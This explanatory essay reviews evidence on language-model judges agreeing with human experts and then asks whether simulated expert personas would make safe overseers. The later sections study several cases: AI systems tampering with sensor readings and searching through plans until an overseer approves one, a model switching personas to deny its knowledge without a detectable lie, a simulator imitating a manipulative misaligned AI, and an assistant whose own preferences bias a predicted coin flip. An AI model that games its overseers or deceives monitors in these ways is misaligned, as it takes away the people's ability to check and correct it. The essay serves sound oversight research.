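A judge that agrees with specialists 68% of the time may be poor or excellent, depending on how often the specialists agree with each other. Several studies have found judges that match or exceed the specialists' own rate of agreement.

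In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 legal and financial tasks from professionals, who also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for grading each answer. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and three language-model judges marked which criteria the answers met.

| Marker | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro F1 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
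| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Two of the judges agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other, scoring slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, another measure of agreement. But the task required little expertise from the judges, because the criteria had to be objective and contain all the information needed to apply them. A judge could check whether an answer discusses a particular section of the tax code without knowing why that section matters.

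In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), the judge, GPT-5.5, had to form an overall opinion of reports that an automated system had written about its own small research projects. GPT-5.5 compared ten pairs of reports. Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI also compared them, five to each pair. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With so few pairs, the uncertainty range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%, so the judge's higher agreement could be chance.

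Neither Akyürek and colleagues nor Artiles and colleagues mention giving the judge an expert role when they describe these comparisons. Judges can evidently reach this level of agreement on some tasks without one, but the results can't show what a role would add.

It may seem odd that a judge could agree with experts more than they agree with each other, but it doesn't have to know more than they do. Suppose each expert gives the more common verdict with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

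q² + (1 − q)²

A judge that always gives the more common verdict agrees with each expert with probability q, which is higher whenever q is between 50% and 100%.

| Experts who give the common verdict | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between an expert and a judge that always gives the common verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 85% |

The middle row fits the research reports well. If 70% of experts give the common verdict, two experts agree 58% of the time, as they did in the study. A judge that gives the common verdict 95% of the time would agree with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority of five experts on about 80% of pairs. GPT-5.5 matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The close match is partly luck, because real pairs differ in difficulty.

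The same calculation makes GPT-4's results on diet and mental health look worse. Specialists who agree with each other 72% to 75% of the time would agree with an ideal judge of this kind about 83% to 85% of the time. When told to be an expert, GPT-4 agreed with the specialists 64% and 68% of the time. A better judge could therefore have agreed with them much more often, although GPT-4 may not have known enough to do so.

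Scores on a scale work in a similar way. In *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), three legal experts scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10, and their scores differed by 1.95 points on average. The researchers then left out one expert at a time and compared that expert and a panel of three models with the average of the other two experts. The panel was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert left out. If each expert's score is a shared view plus an independent error with variance σ², the expected squared distance from the average of two experts is 1.5σ² for a third expert and 0.5σ² for a judge that always gives the shared view, so the third expert's errors give that judge a large advantage.

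The judges in that study were also given expertise in more direct ways than being told to be experts. Two researchers with doctoral-level legal training wrote the prompt and revised it until they were satisfied with the results, and the judges compared each exam answer with a professor's model answer.

The shared view may still be wrong because, as with chess moves, averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but keeps those that everyone makes. Language-model judges share errors too. When Laddha and colleagues combined their five best judges into panels of three, the best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

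### Thirty-eight roles and six scores

Much of the evidence on whether expert roles improve open-ended answers, which have no answer key, also comes from language-model judges. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested 38 roles, such as cardiologist and corporate lawyer, on 1,140 questions. GPT-4o mini answered each question four times: with no role, with a short generic role ("You are an expert economist"), and with a detailed role chosen by each of two automatic methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them. The table gives four of these scores and the average of all six. The last column shows results for the better of the two selection methods, in which a second model picked the role from a shortlist.

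| Quality | No role | Generic role | Selected detailed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The roles changed the character of the answers much more than their overall quality. Detailed roles made answers longer, with more caveats and technical terms. The judge rated these answers deeper but less clear, and the two changes nearly canceled out. Hu and colleagues also found that expert roles improved some aspects of style but lowered accuracy on exams.

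The effect of the selected role depended on the type of question. It raised the average score from 4.38 to 4.40 on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, but lowered it from 4.44 to 4.32 on requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation. The role helped in medicine and psychology but not in finance, law, science or technology. Xiao and colleagues suggest that advice benefits from an expert's caution and structure, whereas an explanation mainly needs to be plain.

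But the only support for the claim that roles helped in psychology is the scores from the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The psychologists in Szymanski's study worried that too much information could harm a client, and GPT-4 often missed this risk. So real psychologists might not prefer the longer answers that the judge scored higher.

### Grading an answer for sounding expert

The depth score has a more serious problem. The detailed roles were written to encourage professional terminology and a specialist's framing. A judge that has learned how experts write from similar text will recognize these features and may count them as depth. An answer could therefore score higher for sounding like an expert's, without any check on whether it contains more expert knowledge.

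Xiao and colleagues used a different model as the judge, which avoids the risk that a model favors its own writing. The evaluation can still be circular, because different models can learn the same association between an expert's manner and a good answer. Giving the judge an expert role as well could make this problem worse if the role makes it favor technical language more.

Researchers could test whether an expert role improves a model's judgment by varying the style and correctness of answers independently. They could write each correct and incorrect answer in both a plain and an expert style. A model that judges content should prefer a plain correct answer to an expert-sounding wrong one. If the expert role made the model do so more often, that would be evidence of better judgment. If the role only raised the scores of expert-sounding answers, it would have made the model reward style.

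Comparing a judge's grades with those of specialists helps, but a judge that agrees with specialists on one task may not be reliable on another. In *PRBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with experts least of the three judges, although those tasks were legal and financial and the judges had detailed criteria. *PersonaEval (2025)* tested whether judges could identify which character was speaking in a dialogue, a basic requirement for grading role-play. It concluded that they were not yet reliable, and that reasoning ability mattered more than training or prompting for specific roles.

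The research-report study shows how a judge's preferences can compound when the same judge selects ideas and then compares them again. Besides comparing reports, GPT-5.5 judged short research ideas from several sources on whether they were plausible but unlikely to occur to most researchers. Ideas from the researchers' own method won 55.6% of their comparisons, and ideas from Claude won 48.9%. The researchers then kept the half of each source's ideas that GPT-5.5 had preferred and had it judge again. Their own method's share rose to 72.2%, and Claude's fell to 27.8%. The second round may have picked out the best ideas or the ones that best matched GPT-5.5's preferences. Ten people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning or computer science had rated a small sample of ideas from both sources for coherence, feasibility, novelty and promise. Both sources averaged 4.03 out of 5.

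## Whether a simulated expert would make a safe overseer

An expert persona could make a model a better judge without making it a safe overseer. An overseer's verdicts are used to train or check another system, and that system may learn to do whatever the overseer misses. The main doubts about using simulated experts as overseers concern what even a perfectly simulated expert would miss.

### The case for predicting better people

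Andreas claims that a language model predicting text sometimes infers part of what the author believes, wants or intends, and that these inferences affect the text it produces. Part of the evidence is a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network still came to track whether a reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether ratings were good or bad with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at an extreme value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews, depending on the value.

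Developers could set a simulated judge's competence the same way they set a reviewer's opinion if models represented it as neatly. Andreas doesn't claim that they do, and describes the known cases as covering only narrow parts of belief and intention. One suggested remedy is to label a small number of training documents with information about their authors' beliefs and goals. A few dozen annotated examples dramatically improved results in earlier research on learning grammar from text.

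Hubinger and colleagues turn this picture into a plan for using powerful models safely. Assuming that nobody has found a way to read out what a model knows, they propose having a model that only predicts predict the most useful work that humans would produce, preferably humans working without AI. They compare the process that collects training data to a camera pointed at the world. Prompting a model then means supposing that the camera recorded some text, and the model has to infer what kind of author and situation would have produced it. In 2023, they considered this approach the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

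When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" (a reference to the Alignment Research Center) in front of the title, it wrote the opening of a report that was supposed to present one. The longer title had changed the kind of document the model predicted. But as they point out, they knew only that the document was presented as a solution, not that it was the model's best attempt at one. Similarly, a simulated expert's verdict may not be the model's best judgment, even if it is presented as an expert's.

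Marks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to assistant models. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training answer is evidence about the kind of character that would give it. The model may be more like an engine that runs simulations than like any character in them, so it could simulate a careful inspector as readily as a careless one. Choosing an overseer would then mean choosing a character, and developers could predict its behavior partly by asking how such a person would act. Marks and colleagues find this account useful but are unsure how complete it is.

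### Four premises

To get from these arguments to a better overseer, four things have to be true:

1. The model represents how good a judge is.
2. A prompt, a label or fine-tuning can set that quality.
3. The model has the knowledge that the better judge would use.
4. The better judge is right where it matters.

Evidence that a model represents a judge's quality has to come from inside the model. If a probe can read an author's reliability from the activations when the text doesn't state it, the model has that information, and if changing those activations changes how good the answers are, the model also uses it. Chess models provide the cleanest evidence of this kind, but chess skill can be measured on a single scale. Someone can judge sensor readings well and contracts badly, so a model may have no general measure of good judgment to adjust. A truthful persona would be close to such a measure,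 but only if reliable authors resemble each other.

Testing whether people can set the quality of a simulated expert requires measuring how closely it matches the real one, in individual cases as well as on average. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) suggests that a particular person is hard to simulate this closely. Its models saw examples of one evaluator's judgments and then predicted that evaluator's verdicts on new items. They were right more often than the one in three expected from guessing, but not significantly more often than if they had always chosen the evaluator's most common label. An overseer like this might have learned how often a judge objects without learning what the judge objects to. A general type, such as a safety engineer, may be easier to simulate than one individual, but an overseer still has to get individual cases right.

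A persona can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know the true boiling point. Similarly, a simulated expert's mistake can come from the expert or from the model. The model may also have the facts but be unable to reason through them. Andreas notes that planning can take an open-ended amount of computation, while a model does a limited amount before each word. Writing out the steps helps, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that people can trust that reasoning only if the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner at every step. As with headroom, the evidence has to come from another method, such as longer reasoning or a probe.

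Experiments on the model alone can't show that the better judge is right. Researchers would have to give real experts the kinds of cases the overseer will face and compare their verdicts with outcomes established in some other way. Agreement with experts isn't enough. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, plans to compare them with a human expert but warns that the expert may not be completely correct. Its goal, a judge that decides as trained people would, is sensible for dental advice but offers less protection when the system can do things that no trained person understands. Questions of value that have no answer key need another kind of evidence as well. Christiano and colleagues set these questions aside and consider only unambiguous facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

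### A hundred tampered readings

An invented example shows how much a better judge could add. An AI system runs a factory, and tampering has falsified 100 of its sensor readings, which makes the factory look safe. Average raters would catch 40 of the false readings. Experts would catch the same 40 and 40 more, and no human would catch the other 20.

Of 100 false readings, a model that predicts average raters catches 40, and a perfect expert simulator catches 80. Even if the expert simulator has inferred that the other 20 are false, it reports them as safe because an expert would.

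If the simulation is imperfect, the gain shrinks. Suppose the model knows enough to recognize 30 of the 40 readings that only experts catch, and the persona gets it to use that knowledge half the time. It then catches 40 + 15 = 55. Knowledge leakage could instead increase the gain, because a model that plays the expert badly might use its own knowledge to flag some of the last 20. That would make it a better overseer than a perfect simulator, but nobody could rely on this happening.

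The example so far treats the 100 readings as fixed, but in the diamond vault the system searches for actions whose results will look good. Suppose a system tries one tampering plan after another until the overseer approves one. Each plan's chance of approval is the share of tampered readings that the overseer misses, which is 60% with average raters and 20% with experts.

| Plans tried | Average raters approve at least one | Experts approve at least one |
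|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 99% | 67% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

With enough attempts, the better overseer's advantage almost disappears unless someone responds to the rejections. If people shut the system down the first time the overseer objects, tampering succeeds 20% of the time with experts and 60% with average raters, no matter how many plans the system would have tried. A simulated expert is therefore much more useful for raising an alarm than for filtering out bad plans while the search continues.

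### Tampering that no human understands

Christiano and colleagues argue that training better judges might never eliminate the last 20, because the tampering could depend on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach the experts more physics, but training a network on data may produce some kinds of knowledge much more cheaply than scientific research does, even when AI does the research. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might cost far less to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the cost of building the system, and human understanding could fall behind the system's predictions within that budget.

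They deliberately reason about the worst case, rejecting a method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument shows that better human judges can't guarantee safety, but not what share of real tampering experts would fail to detect. That share could be 20% or almost none.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formally describes what oversight can't certify when a verdict depends on a distinction the judge can't draw unaided. This limit applies whatever the gap in ability between the overseer and the system. In the factory, if one of the last 20 readings is false but looks exactly like a genuine one to the expert, a consistent expert must give both the same verdict, and so can reject the false reading only by also rejecting the genuine one.

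Developers could also try to extrapolate by collecting verdicts from a series of increasingly careful judges, training a model on all of them, and asking for the verdict of a judge further along the series. The Alignment Research Center considered this proposal in its prize contest and found two ways it could fail. The model might learn to predict a judge who is somewhat better than those in the data but still misses some tampering. Labeling each verdict with the judge's level could prevent this, because the model would have to reproduce each level's mistakes. But the model might then learn how the data was produced at each level, and behave badly when given a level that no real judge could have reached, perhaps by treating the label as an accident. Developers would therefore need more than success at simulating existing experts as evidence that a model can simulate judges better than anyone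 in its training data.

Even a perfectly simulated judge's conclusions depend on what the judge is shown. *ELK Proposal*, a post about the diamond problem, assumes a perfect simulation of the person who labels the training data. The proposal makes the predictor do part of its work through this simulated person, in the hope that it will have to convey what is really happening. Evan Hubinger gave a counterexample in which the predictor instead shows the simulated person what imaginary extra cameras would record. This works in training, where the imaginary footage is accurate. Later, some tampering would fool the imaginary cameras too, and the simulated person would still report that the diamond was safe.

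The author also remarks that such a scheme, if it fails with a simulated human of low intelligence, is unlikely to start working robustly somewhere between low and high intelligence. An expert persona similarly changes the judge from average to excellent but leaves the misleading footage unchanged. The author thought there was a 90% chance that no simple design could avoid every counterexample.

### Asking for a judge who is too good

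Hubinger and colleagues also describe limits to their plan. A model that predicts what people would write today will not produce work that nobody today could plausibly do, even if the model is capable of it. A request for such work may also change what kind of author the model predicts. For example, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a machine by 2022.

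As a hypothetical example, suppose AI systems wrote 1% of the inspection reports in the training data, and that 10% of the AI reports and 10% of the human reports are good. A request for a good report then leaves the probability of an AI author at 1%. But if 10% of the AI reports are flawless and only one in 10,000 human reports is, a request for a flawless report raises that probability to about 91%.

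Hubinger and colleagues worry that if the model predicts an AI author, that AI might be misaligned, and the output might include its attempts to manipulate the reader. This could be dangerous even if the model is less capable than the AI it imitates, just as a person trying hard to act like a malicious superintelligence would be a bad source of advice. Hubinger and colleagues' plan would then be safe only if misaligned AI systems were already unlikely, so it would help least when they are most likely.

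They suggest asking for work that is better than the median human's but no better than the best humans could produce. They also suggest making a series of increasingly demanding requests and stopping once the results no longer improve, since going further adds risk without adding ability. By this standard, it is reasonable to request a competent safety inspector, because such people exist and write reports, but not an infallible one, because text by an infallible inspector would most likely come from fiction or an AI.

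### Whether the persona controls the verdict

Choosing a good character makes an overseer safe only if that character determines the verdicts. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether it does. At one extreme, the model has no aims of its own and only runs the simulation. At the other, it has alien aims and plays the Assistant only as a means to them, so it could drop the role. On a view in between, training might produce a simple mechanism that picks which character should answer.

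Their evidence counts against the view that a trained assistant is still purely a predictor. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 text in which a user promised to assign a probability problem if a coin came up heads, and to ask for a plan to poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. The model then continued the user's text, writing "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. A prediction about a coin shouldn't depend on which task the Assistant prefers. If preferences can affect a predicted coin flip, they might also affect a predicted expert's verdict, although nobody appears to have tested this.

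Marks and colleagues also show how a system could mislead people without any character lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who can deny it truthfully, whenever someone asks about those Olympics. An overseer whose training penalized some kinds of warning could similarly learn to switch to a less knowledgeable inspector whenever such a warning was needed, and a monitor that looked for lies might not detect this.

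It's unclear whether this problem will grow. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give a model more opportunity to develop aims that don't belong to any character it simulates. But post-training expanded substantially during 2025, and they did not find that their account had become worse at predicting how assistants behave.

### Asking for the truth directly

One objection is that simulating an expert is unnecessary. If the model knows that a reading is false, people should just ask it. An honest answer would reveal everything the model knew, including any of the last 20 readings it had worked out.

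That answer is hard to get. A human simulator can pass any honesty training that relies on human labels. Adding "answer truthfully" to the prompt does not solve the problem, because many sincere people are wrong. Andreas raises the deeper doubt that a model trained on text by people who contradict one another may have no beliefs of its own, only representations of what different authors believe. In that case, even a direct question gets some author's answer, and the expert persona at least specifies which author people want.

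The probes that recovered correct answers from quirky models are evidence against this reply, because they found information that the models' answers did not express. Developers have also trained an assistant model's default character to be accurate, so asking the model directly already chooses a persona, and this is the baseline an expert persona has to beat. Where experts can check the results, developers can use whichever method does better. A faithful expert can't help with the last 20 readings, so any solution for them has to extract the model's own information.

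Asking the model both directly and as a simulated expert could also be useful. If its direct answer is that a reading is false but its simulated expert's answer is that the reading is safe, the disagreement is worth investigating, because the model has either made a mistake or found something an expert would miss. Agreement would not be very reassuring, because a human simulator could give the same wrong answer to both questions.

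### Copying experts' manner and mistakes

The other objection is that a simulated expert may sound like an expert without having an expert's knowledge, and that where it does have that knowledge, it will repeat the mistakes experts share.

Testing can deal with much of the problem of a simulated expert sounding more competent than it is. Developers can tamper with some readings and count how many the expert catches, regardless of how confident or technical its explanations are. Because they did the tampering, they know the right answers even in cases that would fool other people. The test can therefore include tampering that an observer would miss, but only if a person could devise it.

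Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. In the factory, replacing average raters still helps despite these mistakes, because average raters miss everything the experts miss and 40 more readings. But real experts can have blind spots that other people lack, which is a reason to keep some ordinary raters. Simulating several experts and requiring them to agree would remove some individual slips. But the Alignment Research Center argues that requiring agreement between reporters helps only if at least some of them already report what the model knows. If they all simulate people, they can all make the same mistake.

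The overseer may also share mistakes with the system it checks. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites work by Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that oversight gets worse when the judge is similar to the system it judges. If the same model plays the expert and runs the factory, a gap in its knowledge can keep it from noticing the tampering in either role. Using a different model for the expert would reduce that risk, but the two models could still have learned the same mistakes from the same human experts.
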